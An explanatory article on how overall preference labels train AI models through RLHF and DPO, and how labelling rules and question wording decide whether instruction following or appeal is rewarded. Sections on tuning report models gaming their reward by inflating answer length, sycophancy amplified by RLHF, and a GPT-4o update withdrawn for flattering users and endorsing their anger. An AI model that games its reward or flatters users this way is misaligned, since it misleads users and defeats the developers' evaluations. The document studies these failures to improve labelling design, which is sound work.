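# Instruction following versus appeal in overall preference labels

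## What an overall preference label is and how it trains a model

An overall preference label is a person's single verdict on which of two or more outputs of an AI model is better, all things considered. Developers of chatbots and image generators collect large numbers of these verdicts from paid labellers and ordinary users, and use them late in training to make a model produce more of what people choose. This stage is called preference tuning, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits tasks where outputs can't be checked against a correct answer. Nobody can write a formula for a good poem, for example, but most people can say which of two poems they prefer. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the fact that judging is easier than producing as a core reason why the data work so well.

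A single overall preference label reflects both how well an output follows the prompt and how appealing it is to read. These qualities don't always go together. An output can ignore half the prompt and still be a pleasure to read, so a model trained on these labels can produce more appealing outputs while getting worse at following instructions.

### From a click to a tuned model

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a chatbot for a product description of a steel water bottle, in at most 100 words and with no exclamation marks. The chatbot produces two answers. Answer A keeps to both limits but reads like a specification sheet. Answer B vividly describes a scene on a mountain path at dawn, but it has 140 words and two exclamation marks. Both describe the bottle accurately. A labeller sees the answers side by side, with a question such as "Which response is better?", and chooses B.

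Training keeps only the prompt, the winner and the loser from this event. Some interfaces collect more detail. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, but Lambert notes that the developers reduced each grade to a binary signal before training. Midjourney, an image generator, shows several pictures for each prompt and treats the one the user selects as the winner. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that labellers for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

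The developers then fit a reward model to the pairs. This is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that gives a single number, the reward, for any prompt and output. To connect rewards with clicks they need an assumption about how people choose, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Under it, the log-odds of preferring one output to another equal the difference of their rewards:

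$$P(\text{B preferred to A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}$$

If B has a reward of 1.4 and A a reward of 1.0, the gap is 0.4 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.67), or about a 60% chance that a labeller prefers B. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. To learn rewards from labellers' choices, the developers adjust the network until its predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. If 60 of 100 labellers chose B, the best-fitting gap would be the natural logarithm of 60/40, again about 0.4. Such disagreement is common, and InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

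Few pairs get a hundred votes, so the network has to pool what it learns across thousands of prompts. It rewards whatever winning responses tend to have in common, even on prompts where no labeller has voted. The same method applies to image generators. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes it using pairs of images and the same formula, and notes that the fitted model can score a single image without comparing it to another, which makes it useful for filtering as well as training.

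The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Adding five points to both changes no prediction, so a reward of 1.4 doesn't show whether the bottle description kept to 100 words. The winner is the better of the two answers shown, but both may have been wrong.

In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely while a penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the labelled pairs, raising the probability of each winner relative to its loser. It is simpler to run, but it makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption and uses the same preference labels, so switching to it doesn't change what influenced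 those labels.

### What the click on B leaves out

Labellers can click on B for different reasons and leave the same record. One counts the words and decides that the livelier prose is worth the extra length. Another never notices the limit, a third reads "100 words" as a rough guide, and a fourth, near the end of a long shift, assumes the longer answer is the more careful one. The first labeller applied a compensatory rule, under which enough of one quality makes up for a lack of another. A shop whose page template cuts text off at 100 words would want a non-compensatory rule, under which appealing prose can't make up for exceeding the limit.

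Labellers may record the missing information alongside the label. InstructGPT's labellers filled in a form for each output, with yes-or-no boxes for whether it satisfied a constraint in the instruction, whether it failed at the task, and whether it made things up. Ouyang and colleagues used these boxes to describe how the finished models behaved, but the reward model's training objective used only the rankings.

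Three attributes need separating before anyone can say what a label rewards.

Instruction following is how closely an output does what the prompt asked. In the bottle example, it covers the word limit and the ban on exclamation marks. If a prompt asks for an image of three red apples on a blue plate, a picture with four apples doesn't fully follow the instructions. Image researchers often call this faithfulness to the prompt.

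Appeal is how attractive an output is, regardless of whether it does what was asked. Tidy formatting and a friendly tone add to it, as does the mountain path in Answer B. In the apple picture, the appeal comes from the warm light and sharp detail, however many apples there are.

Accuracy is whether an output's factual statements are true. A description that says the bottle keeps water cold for 24 hours when it does so for only 12 is inaccurate, even if the description has 95 words and no exclamation marks. Images can be inaccurate too. A labelled drawing of the heart may have a handsome style and every label the prompt required, but with the left and right ventricles swapped.

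The same feature can be a matter of instruction following or of appeal depending on the prompt, so an auditor can't sort outputs without reading the prompt. The 140-word answer breaks the word limit, but without that limit its length would be a question of appeal, and some readers would like the extra length. If the shop owner had asked for "vivid" copy, vividness would have been part of instruction following, and answer A would also have failed to follow an instruction.

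Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, made similar distinctions when they asked crowdworkers to mark errors in model outputs, including product descriptions. They used separate error types for missing a formatting or length requirement in the prompt and for stating something false. They argue that a single overall score hides the trade-offs the labeller made. The crowdworkers found some errors much harder to judge than others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.94 on whether an answer had refused the request and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error.

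That difference in effort affects which response the labeller picks. Anyone can see at a glance that B is livelier, but noticing the exclamation marks takes a second look, and telling 140 words from 100 means counting. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, presents a mathematical model in which labellers with limited time attend to features that are easy to check, such as fluency, length, format and confidence. In this model, a nearly even vote may hide a large difference that few labellers noticed. The Bradley–Terry formula would treat that vote as evidence of a small gap in quality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns more simply that a labeller may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

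### Why the mix matters more in training than in a single vote

One mistaken click on B does little harm, since the shop owner only has to trim a text that is too long. But training turns the pattern behind many clicks into a target, so a modest tendency in the votes can become an overwhelming one in the model.

The arithmetic is short. Rafailov and colleagues restate a known result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The ideal outcome is the starting model, reweighted by reward:

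$$\text{tuned probability} \;\propto\; \text{starting probability} \times e^{\,r/\beta}$$

Here β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, and a smaller β lets it move further. Say the starting model writes A-like and B-like answers equally often, and B-like answers have a reward 0.4 higher. With β at 1, the tuned model writes B-like answers 60% of the time, the same as the share of labellers who preferred them. With β at 0.1, the odds become e⁴ to 1, about 55 to 1, and the tuned model writes B-like answers 98% of the time. It almost stops writing the plain answer that kept to the limits, even though four labellers in ten preferred it. Real training only approximates this ideal, but a β of 0.1 is not unusual. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5.

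Using the reward model only to pick among finished answers has a similar effect. If a chatbot drafts eight answers, each equally likely to be A-like or B-like, and the reward model always scores the B-like ones higher by any margin, an A-like answer is picked only when all eight are A-like, which happens once in 256 tries.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove the general version in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. The paper is about sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is mistaken, but the theorem covers any trait measurable in an output, including a broken word limit. In the ideal case above, tuning makes a trait more common exactly when the reward weighting, the exponential term in the formula, is higher on average for the starting model's answers that have the trait than for those that don't. The size of the shift also depends on how much the starting model's answers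 vary in that trait, so tuning can't amplify overruns if the starting model never exceeds a word limit.

The starting model also explains why training tends to raise the reward in the easiest way. Suppose the example included a third kind of answer that is vivid and keeps to both limits. It is the best of the three and earns the highest reward, but it is hard to write, and the starting model produces it only 2% of the time. The rewards and starting shares below are invented, and the last column is calculated from the formula.

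| Kind of answer | Share before tuning | Reward | Share after tuning, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, within the limits | 49% | 0 | 1.6% |
| Vivid, over the limits | 49% | 0.4 | 88.6% |
| Vivid, within the limits | 2% | 0.5 | 9.8% |

The best answer becomes five times as common but remains much less common than the over-long kind, because the penalty discourages large departures from the starting model. It overtakes the over-long kind only once β falls to about 0.03.

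Writing longer answers is the best-documented easy way for a model to earn a higher reward. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports a run in which standard reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, doubled the average answer on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A modified reward that gave less credit for long answers raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 and left the average at 1,178 tokens, so the model could have improved as much without the extra length. Most prompts set no word limit, and unneeded length is only tiresome there, but it fails the bottle prompt, which does set one.

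A model can carry a habit from one kind of prompt to another, even when nobody meant to reward that habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. The cause was a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward scored outputs with the creature words above outputs for the same task without them. Developers applied the reward only under the Nerdy setting, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that setting. The reward was a designed style signal and no human chose between pairs, so the case isn't evidence of how labellers vote. But a model that learned to favour long, lively answers on open-ended prompts could carry that habit over to prompts with a length limit in the same way.

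Training on overall preference labels does not inevitably weaken instruction following. Labellers found that InstructGPT's models followed explicit constraints more often than GPT-3, the model they were trained from. This comparison is weak evidence, because GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions and InstructGPT had also been trained to imitate answers written by people. Still, tuning can improve instruction following when labellers notice broken constraints and vote against the answers that break them.

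Checking the result against more labels of the same kind won't show which way it went. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then tuned models to score well on the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score peaked and then fell. Lambert's *Lecture 9* stresses that this differs from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. Here the score rises on new prompts too, but it no longer reflects what people wanted.

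Some developers design their training to limit this weakness's effects. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe for an open model, puts its reward-model stage last, to give training less time to exploit the reward, and adds a length penalty. It also excludes instruction-following prompts from that stage, on the ground that the reward model could not reliably assess complex constraints.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, each of which is an overall judgment of a single answer. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery.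 Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, and it released the update because the users who tried it in trials seemed to like it.

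## Deciding which rule the label should follow: trade-offs, cut-offs or priorities

Labellers who are asked "Which response is better?" must decide for themselves how much a broken instruction counts. Psychologists and economists have studied the same problem since the 1950s, mostly in choices between job applicants, cameras or bets, where each option is better in one respect and worse in another. They have described a handful of decision rules. A labelling guideline that doesn't specify one of these rules leaves each labeller to choose one.

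### The rules, applied to three answers

A school secretary asks a chatbot for a note to parents about a museum trip. The note must fit in 80 words, give the pick-up time and avoid abbreviations. The chatbot writes three versions, and the secretary counts the constraints each one meets and rates its appeal from 1 to 10.

| Answer | Description | Constraints met | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stiff, but meets every constraint | 3 | 4 |
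| B | Friendly, but uses "approx." | 2 | 7 |
| C | Charming, but has 120 words and no pick-up time | 1 | 10 |

The most familiar rule is the weighted sum. The secretary multiplies each score by the importance of its attribute and adds up the results:

$$\text{total} = w_1 \times \text{constraints met} + w_2 \times \text{appeal}$$

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, treats this as a simple case of the additive model and cites Debreu (1960) and Luce and Tukey (1964) for the model's formal foundations. The rule is compensatory. With equal weights, the totals are 7, 9 and 11, so C wins.

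With equal weights, the winner depends on the arbitrary choice of scales. On the original scales, one constraint is worth one point of appeal, and C wins. If the secretary first converts both scores to fractions of their maximum, the totals become 1.40, 1.37 and 1.33, and A wins. On the original scales, all three answers tie when a constraint is worth three points of appeal; C wins if it is worth less, and A wins if it is worth more. No choice of weights puts B alone at the top, although B may well be the note a sensible secretary would send.

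A cut-off rule, which rejects anything below a set minimum, can select B. If the secretary requires at least two constraints to be met and then goes by appeal, C is rejected and B beats A by 7 to 4. The usual source for such rules is a 1970 paper by Einhorn. *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing* (Ogilvie, 1978) describes Einhorn's conjunctive model as a strategy of multiple cut-offs, in which an option has to reach the minimum on every attribute that has one. A looser version, which *Probabilistic subset conjunction* calls subset conjunction, requires an option to meet only some minimum number of criteria, such as two out of three. Einhorn also modelled a disjunctive rule, under which one outstanding quality is enough, and C would pass that on charm alone.

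Under a priority rule, the secretary compares the notes on the most important attribute and turns to the next only to break a tie. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (Goswami, Mitra and Sen, 2021) traces the mathematics of this rule to a 1975 paper by Fishburn. If constraints come first, A wins with three, and the secretary doesn't compare appeal.

Fishburn also stated an exact condition, called non-compensation, for refusing to trade one attribute against another. If the same attributes favour the left-hand answer in two pairs of answers, and the same attributes favour the right-hand one, a person who satisfies the condition picks the same side both times, however large or small the differences on each attribute are. Lahiri (2025), in *Lexicographic Preferences over Random Availability Functions*, likewise traces this condition to the 1975 paper, and Fishburn returned to the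 subject in *Noncompensatory preferences* (1976).

The priority rule meets this condition, but the secretary's cut-off doesn't. A is better than B on constraints but worse on appeal, and B compares with C in the same way. Yet B wins both comparisons, the first on appeal because both notes reach the minimum, and the second because C doesn't reach it. So a cut-off is non-compensatory in the ordinary sense, since C's charm can't make up for missing the minimum, but not in Fishburn's stricter sense. If the secretary recorded only whether each note reached the minimum, the cut-off would work like a priority rule with that pass or fail as its most important attribute. The results would differ only when every note failed, in which case a priority rule would select the most charming note and a cut-off would select none.

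Strict priority is hard to defend when the options differ only slightly on the most important attribute. Tversky (1969) describes an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. The employer treats applicants within three IQ points of each other as equally intelligent and hires the more experienced one. A priority rule that ignores small differences in this way is called a lexicographic semiorder.

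A rule that ignores small differences in constraints met and decides those cases on appeal can produce a cycle. Suppose the secretary ignores a difference of one constraint, and note A meets one more constraint than B, which meets one more than C. If B is more appealing than A, and C is more appealing than B, then B beats A and C beats B. But A beats C, because a difference of two constraints is too large to ignore. No note beats both of the others, so the winner depends on which two the secretary happens to compare.

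*Elimination by aspects* (Tversky, 1972) makes the order of the criteria random. A person picks one desirable feature, with more important features more likely to be picked, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats until one option remains. Suppose the secretary gives "at least two constraints" a weight of 3, "appeal of 7 or more" a weight of 2, and "appeal of 9 or more" a weight of 1. Half the time, the secretary picks the constraints first, which removes C, and the appeal of 7 then removes A, so B wins. A third of the time, the secretary picks the appeal of 7 first, which removes A, and B then beats C three times in four. In the remaining sixth, the secretary picks the appeal of 9 first, and C wins because no other option has it. Overall, B wins 75% of the time and C wins 25%. The secretary's values never change, but someone who saw only the choices might attribute the variation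 to carelessness.

Elimination by aspects also handles near-duplicates, which matters when an image generator shows several similar pictures. In *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, Kohli and Jedidi (2015) work through an old example about records. Someone is about equally likely to choose a Beethoven symphony or a Debussy suite, and the shop adds a second recording of the same symphony. Under elimination by aspects, the person still chooses Debussy about half the time, and the two Beethoven recordings share the rest. The many-option version of the Bradley–Terry model would give each record a third.

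### What people do

In a 1969 paper, Tversky tested whether people's real choices can form a cycle, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. The five bets ranged from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00, and neighbouring bets differed by 25 cents and by one twenty-fourth in the chance of winning. The cards gave the prize in figures but showed the chance only as a slice of a disc, so a small difference in money was easier to see than a small difference in chance. After a trial session with 18 Harvard students, Tversky kept the eight whose choices already showed signs of a cycle. Each of them then chose between every pair of bets 20 times over five weeks.

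One student took the bigger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring bets, but preferred the $5.00 bet to the $4.00 one only 15% of the time. Six of the eight students showed some cycle of this kind in their preferences. When two bets were close, students tended to choose by the attribute that was easy to see.

In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill, with instructions that intellectual ability mattered most. Tversky again selected participants in advance, this time 15 out of 36. Of their sets of three choices, 31% formed a cycle, compared with about 20% expected from inconsistent choices alone. None of the students had noticed. When shown the record, one said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but called the rule a reasonable way to choose once it was explained. Labellers' accounts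 of how they decide may be no more reliable than these students' were.

Later researchers disputed how much of this was noise. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne corrected Tversky's statistical test and found that only one participant's cycles were significant. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, also object to the reasoning. They imagine an adviser who picks the alumni centre over the library two-thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two-thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two-thirds of the time. The adviser consistently chooses the place nearest to that day's classroom, but teaches in three different buildings. A labeller whose priorities shift between sessions could produce the same pattern, and so could a group of labellers who each have a consistent ranking.

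Regenwetter and colleagues found that such shifting but consistent preferences could explain the data for seven of Tversky's eight participants, within the limits of chance. They also repeated the bets with 18 students they hadn't screened and found significant violations in only one. Birnbaum (2010) likewise found that few people's choices fit any lexicographic semiorder.

Later studies have partly restored the case for cycles. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries to produce cycles and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications. A model that produces cycles fitted best for two-thirds of the participants about whom their models made a prediction. For about a fifth of all participants, the better-fitting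 of these cycle-producing models was compensatory, meaning that people compare the options attribute by attribute and weigh the differences. Some people probably choose in cycles when the options are designed to produce them. But a cycle in a set of labels wouldn't show that labellers were following a priority rule, because trade-offs can produce cycles too.

There is better evidence that people change rules to suit the task. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, explain this as a balance between effort and accuracy. They measured each rule's effort by counting its small mental steps, such as reading a value or comparing two values. They then ran ten rules on thousands of simulated choices. Accuracy was 1 if a rule always found the option with the highest weighted sum and 0 if it did no better than picking at random.

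With no time limit, the full weighted sum took 160 steps on average. Elimination by aspects took 85 steps and reached an accuracy of about 0.65. When one attribute mattered far more than the others, looking at that attribute alone gave about 90% of the full accuracy with 40% of the effort. When the attributes mattered about equally, adding up the scores without weights did nearly as well with half the effort.

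A limit of 50 steps changed the ranking of the rules. In one setting, the accuracy of the weighted sum fell to 0.2, while that of elimination by aspects fell only from 0.69 to 0.56. The weighted sum examines one option completely before starting on the next, so time runs out before it reaches some options. A labeller who studies the first answer closely and skims the second has the same problem.

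Payne and colleagues then watched 16 students choose between bets on a screen that hid each number in a box until the student pointed at it. With 15 seconds per choice, the students opened 17 boxes instead of 35 and spent less time on each. They also moved slightly towards comparing all the bets on one attribute at a time, as elimination by aspects requires, though the shift fell just short of statistical significance. They moved much further in that direction when one outcome was far more likely than the rest and so mattered most. This suggests that a guideline that clearly ranks the attributes may change how labellers read more than a deadline does. Payne had also found in 1976 that people use simplifying rules more often as options are added. Someone ranking nine answers is therefore more likely to start by throwing some out than someone comparing two.

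The accuracy scores measure agreement with the weighted sum, which may not give the right answer. If the note must include the pick-up time, a labeller who weighs everything perfectly and chooses C has still made a mistake.

Paying labellers by the task adds another kind of time pressure, since every extra minute costs them money. *When time is money* reports experiments in which participants could earn less the longer they took. Participants did worse when told to aim for accuracy than when told to save effort. Asking labellers to be careful may therefore achieve little if they lose pay by slowing down.

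Many people combine rules, screening out the unacceptable options and then weighing up the rest. Gilbride and Allenby (2004) modelled shoppers this way in *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules*. An option that fails the screen cannot be chosen, however good it is otherwise, and those that pass compete on their overall merits. In their data on cameras, a screen that required a minimum on several attributes fitted better than one that an option could pass on a single attribute. Payne and colleagues simulated a similar combination, which eliminated options until three or fewer remained and then used a weighted sum. It was among the best rules except under the tightest time limit.

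It is hard to tell from the choices alone which rule produced them. Ogilvie notes that earlier research had found that weighted sums approximate human judgments well in many kinds of situations. *Probabilistic subset conjunction* warns that a standard regression can fit such data well and still misrepresent how people decided. A developer who wants labellers to apply a cut-off is safer telling them so than looking for signs of one afterwards.

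### Should an explicit instruction be a requirement?

How shoppers and students choose doesn't settle what a labeller should reward. RewardBench 2, which introduces a test for reward models, says it is unclear whether meeting a constraint should matter more than overall quality.

The main reason to treat an instruction as a requirement is that the person who wrote it usually knows something the labeller doesn't. The secretary's note may have to fit on a printed slip. A labeller who decides that C's charm makes up for 40 extra words is making that trade-off for the secretary, who may find that the last three lines don't print. The missing pick-up time is worse, because parents need to know when to collect their children, however charming the note is.

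Labellers can also settle whether a response meets a requirement. Two people can look for the pick-up time and see whether it is there, even if they may never agree on how many points of appeal a response should lose for an abbreviation. Requirements direct attention to things that hurried readers tend to miss.

But some constraints are trivial. Under a strict priority rule, the secretary sends the stiff note A instead of the friendly note B because B says "approx." A fourth note that was as good as C and included the pick-up time would also lose to A if it ran to 81 words. Goswami and colleagues think strict priority is weak in marginal cases like these, where an option is slightly worse on the leading attribute and much better on the next. They think the rule is reasonable where differences are never marginal, as with two phone models whose prices and storage are far apart. By that standard,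 strict priority is reasonable when a note omits the pick-up time, but not when it runs one word over the limit.

An answer can also comply with the constraints and still be useless. "Sorry, I am unable to help" fits in 80 words and contains no abbreviations, so it meets two of the three constraints and passes the secretary's cut-off, while C fails. "Museum trip. Collect children at three." meets all three and ties with A, though it doesn't tell parents which day the trip is.

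Some instructions can't be met honestly. If a user asks for ten studies on a narrow subject and only six exist, a rule that rejects any list shorter than ten rewards a model for inventing four. Other instructions have no clear line between success and failure. Two careful people can disagree about whether a note is "friendly", and a cut-off would reject the note over that small difference of opinion.

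These are good objections to a single cut-off on a count of constraints, but they don't rule out requirements altogether. The count gives the pick-up time and the abbreviation equal weight, though the pick-up time matters more to a parent. A better rule sets separate minimums for accuracy, usefulness, and the instructions whose breach would spoil the output. Labellers then trade off everything else, including the minor instructions, among the answers that pass. This conjunctive rule followed by a weighted sum resembles the pattern Gilbride and Allenby fitted to camera buyers, so it shouldn't feel unnatural to labellers.

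Under this rule the secretary would require the pick-up time and, if the slip is small, the word limit. That eliminates C and the refusal, as well as the six-word note, because parents couldn't act on it. B then beats A unless "approx." lowers its appeal by more than three points. If many of the parents are still learning English, it might do so, or the ban on abbreviations might deserve to be a requirement. The importance of an instruction depends on why someone gave it, and prompts often don't include the reason. Designers then have to guess, and they should write their guess into the guideline so that labellers don't each make a different one.

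### Questions to settle for each kind of instruction

1. What does the user lose if an output breaks this instruction, and how long would it take to put right? Deleting an exclamation mark takes a second, but a missing pick-up time means a call to the school.
2. Is a near miss almost as good? If it is, the guideline should fix a range, such as 450 to 550 words for "about 500", and judge each output against it. Telling labellers to ignore small differences between two outputs invites the cycles that Tversky described.
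3. Can a labeller check it in the time available? If a word limit is a requirement, the interface should show a word count.
4. Could a model obey it only by making something up? Accuracy then needs its own minimum, and an honest shortfall should pass.
5. What else must the output do to be worth having? For the school note, a parent should be able to act on it without asking for more information.
6. How many requirements are there, and does one matter far more than the rest? *Simple Models for Multiattribute Choice with Many Alternatives* compared shortcuts for options described only by yes-or-no attributes, again taking a weighted sum as the right answer. Eliminating options one attribute at a time worked well over a range of conditions. Where strengths could largely make up for weaknesses, counting the yeses and using elimination to break ties worked better. A simple count is therefore a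 reasonable shortcut for minor instructions, but not for requirements.
7. What should the labeller record if every output fails? A "neither is acceptable" option keeps the less bad of two failures from entering the data as a success. A separate note of which came closer preserves the comparison.

The answers differ from one instruction to the next, even within a single prompt. These are reasonable starting points for some common kinds:

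| Instruction | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Reply in valid JSON" (a data format) | Cut-off with no tolerance | A program may be unable to read anything else |
| "At most 80 words", for a printed slip | Cut-off, with a displayed word count | Extra lines won't print |
| "About 500 words" | Cut-off at the edges of a fixed range | The user has already allowed some leeway |
| "Keep it friendly" | Trade-off | It is a matter of degree, and labellers will disagree |
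| "List ten studies" | Cut-off on accuracy, trade-off on the number | Six real studies are better than ten with four inventions |
| "Three red apples", for a counting lesson | Cut-off on the number | A fourth apple makes the exercise wrong |
| "Three red apples", for a café wall | Trade-off | A handsome picture of four may do just as well |

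## Wording the question and choosing the answer format

Labellers given the right rule can still apply another one, because the weight people give an attribute depends partly on how they are asked. Classical decision theory assumes that two logically equivalent ways of asking should put the options in the same order, just as different ways of weighing two objects should agree on which is heavier. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988, reprinted 2012) call this assumption procedure invariance in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*. Experiments since the 1970s have found many cases where it fails, and some bear directly on the design of a labelling task.

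### Choosing exaggerates the main attribute

The best-known disagreement between answer formats is between choosing and matching. In a matching task, a person fills in a missing value so that two options become equally good. Tversky and colleagues give the example of asking what chance of winning $750 is as attractive as one chance in ten of winning $2,500. Someone who has matched two options should have no reason to prefer either of them. In practice, the more important attribute counts for more in choosing than in matching, which psychologists call the prominence effect. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky, in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, describe choices as more lexicographic than matches, meaning that choices look more as if people decided by the most important attribute first.

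The effect can be large. Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022), in *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, asked 1,217 Swedish adults to compare two cancer treatments. One cost a million kronor per patient and killed 1% of those treated. The other killed nobody, and participants filled in the cost that would make it as attractive as the first. Later in the survey, they had to choose between the same two treatments, with their own figure filled in. If they had been indifferent, about half would have picked each treatment, but 90% picked the safer one. In a second case, where the risk was paralysis, 94% did. Among specialists in setting health-care priorities, the figures were 81% and 86%.

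The test has weaknesses. Only 660 of the 1,217 adults gave a usable price in the cancer case, because the rest priced the safer treatment no higher than the risky one. The safer option also removed the risk entirely, which may be more persuasive than cutting it from 2% to 1%. And the results measure how often people abandoned their stated trade-off, but not by how much. Still, even people who set such priorities for a living made choices that were inconsistent with their matching answers.

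There are two main explanations. Persson and colleagues stress that people want to be able to justify a choice, and "nobody dies" is easier to defend than "it was cheaper". *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* (1999) instead points to the goal of the task. People who have to tell options apart look for a decisive difference, which the prominent attribute provides, while people who have to make options equal must attend to both attributes. Three studies supported this account, which also covers tasks other than choosing and matching.

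Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that when people judged how strongly they preferred one option to the other, they favoured the option that was better on the main attribute about as much as when they chose between the two. When they rated the options, this tendency was weaker than in choosing but stronger than in matching. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale for strength of preference. Such a scale probably yields finer grades of the same judgment as a forced choice, with much the same weighting of attributes. Scoring each answer separately is more likely to change the weights.

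The units of the answer also affect judgments. Slovic and colleagues gave 77 students two facts about each of twelve companies: its market value in dollars the year before and its current rank by profit. Half the students predicted the company's new market value in dollars, and half predicted its rank by market value. When the two facts conflicted, the dollar group favoured the company with the higher dollar value 72% of the time, and the rank group did so only 39% of the time. People seem to give an attribute more weight when it matches the scale of the answer. A scale that runs from "disliked it" to "loved it" may therefore lead raters to give extra weight to likeability, although these experiments used money, grades and ranks rather than prose.

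### Which attribute stands out when nobody has checked the constraints?

If doing what was asked is the most important attribute, the prominence effect should make labellers favour it even more strongly in side-by-side choices than they would in a considered trade-off. This protection for instruction following depends on two conditions that labelling tasks often fail to meet.

A forced choice gives extra weight to instruction following only if labellers regard it as the main attribute. In the medical experiment, few people would dispute that deaths matter more than kronor. Labellers comparing two descriptions of a water bottle have no such shared ranking, and some may think that product copy exists to sell the product. For them, the main attribute is the lively prose of answer B, and a forced choice exaggerates its importance.

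The participants in these experiments read the attributes from a table, with the risk of death printed beside the cost. Labellers read two finished texts, so they also have to notice the differences themselves. If they don't notice that a text breaks a word limit, that can't influence their choice, even if they care about limits.

*Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* defines the prominent attribute as the "most important or salient" one. In a printed table, the most important attribute is usually also the most salient. In the bottle example, however, the word limit may be the most important attribute while the mountain path at dawn is the most noticeable. A labeller who needs a difference to settle the choice will probably use the one they have already noticed. This is an inference, because none of these experiments tested two pieces of writing with an unchecked constraint. But it means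 that the prominence effect can't be relied on to favour instruction following and may well work against it.

If the interface instead displays the result of the check, such as "140 words, limit 100" under answer B, the labeller can see the failure and easily defend choosing answer A. The prominence effect then favours answer A, possibly too much. The Swedish participants rejected an option they had just called equally good, and labellers who see a red cross may likewise reject a good answer over a slip they would forgive if asked to weigh it. A displayed check therefore suits real requirements, but for minor instructions it can push labellers towards a strict priority rule.

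A matching question can show how large a violation labellers would tolerate. For the bottle, the question could be "How many words long would B have to be before you would rather use A?" An answer of 115 means the labeller treats the limit as fairly firm, while 200 means the labeller hardly cares about it. Many people in the medical study gave unusable prices, so this question is better for probing a small sample than for collecting every label.

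### One answer at a time or two side by side

Some attributes mean little until there is something to compare them with. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students what salary they would offer a programmer who would work in a language called KY. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 KY programs. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Some students saw both candidates, and others saw only one. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, report the average offers:

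| Candidate | Seen side by side | Seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| 70 programs, grade average 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| 10 programs, grade average 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

The students knew what a good grade was, but they couldn't tell whether 70 programs was a lot until they saw a candidate with 10. Hsee calls an attribute hard to evaluate if people can't tell how good a value is without a comparison. Such an attribute has little influence when people judge each option alone, and more when they see the options together.

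A second experiment, with 202 students, tested this explanation by changing what people knew. One CD player had less sound distortion than the other (0.003% against 0.01%) but held fewer discs (5 against 20). Without further information, students who saw both players offered more for the clearer sound ($228 against $204), while those who saw only one offered more for the larger capacity ($256 against $212). Another group learned that distortion in most players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. These students offered more for the clearer sound whether they saw both players ($222 against $186) or only one ($222 against $177). The added information gave people a way to judge sound quality but presumably didn't make it more important to them, so Hsee argues that prominence alone can't explain the reversal.

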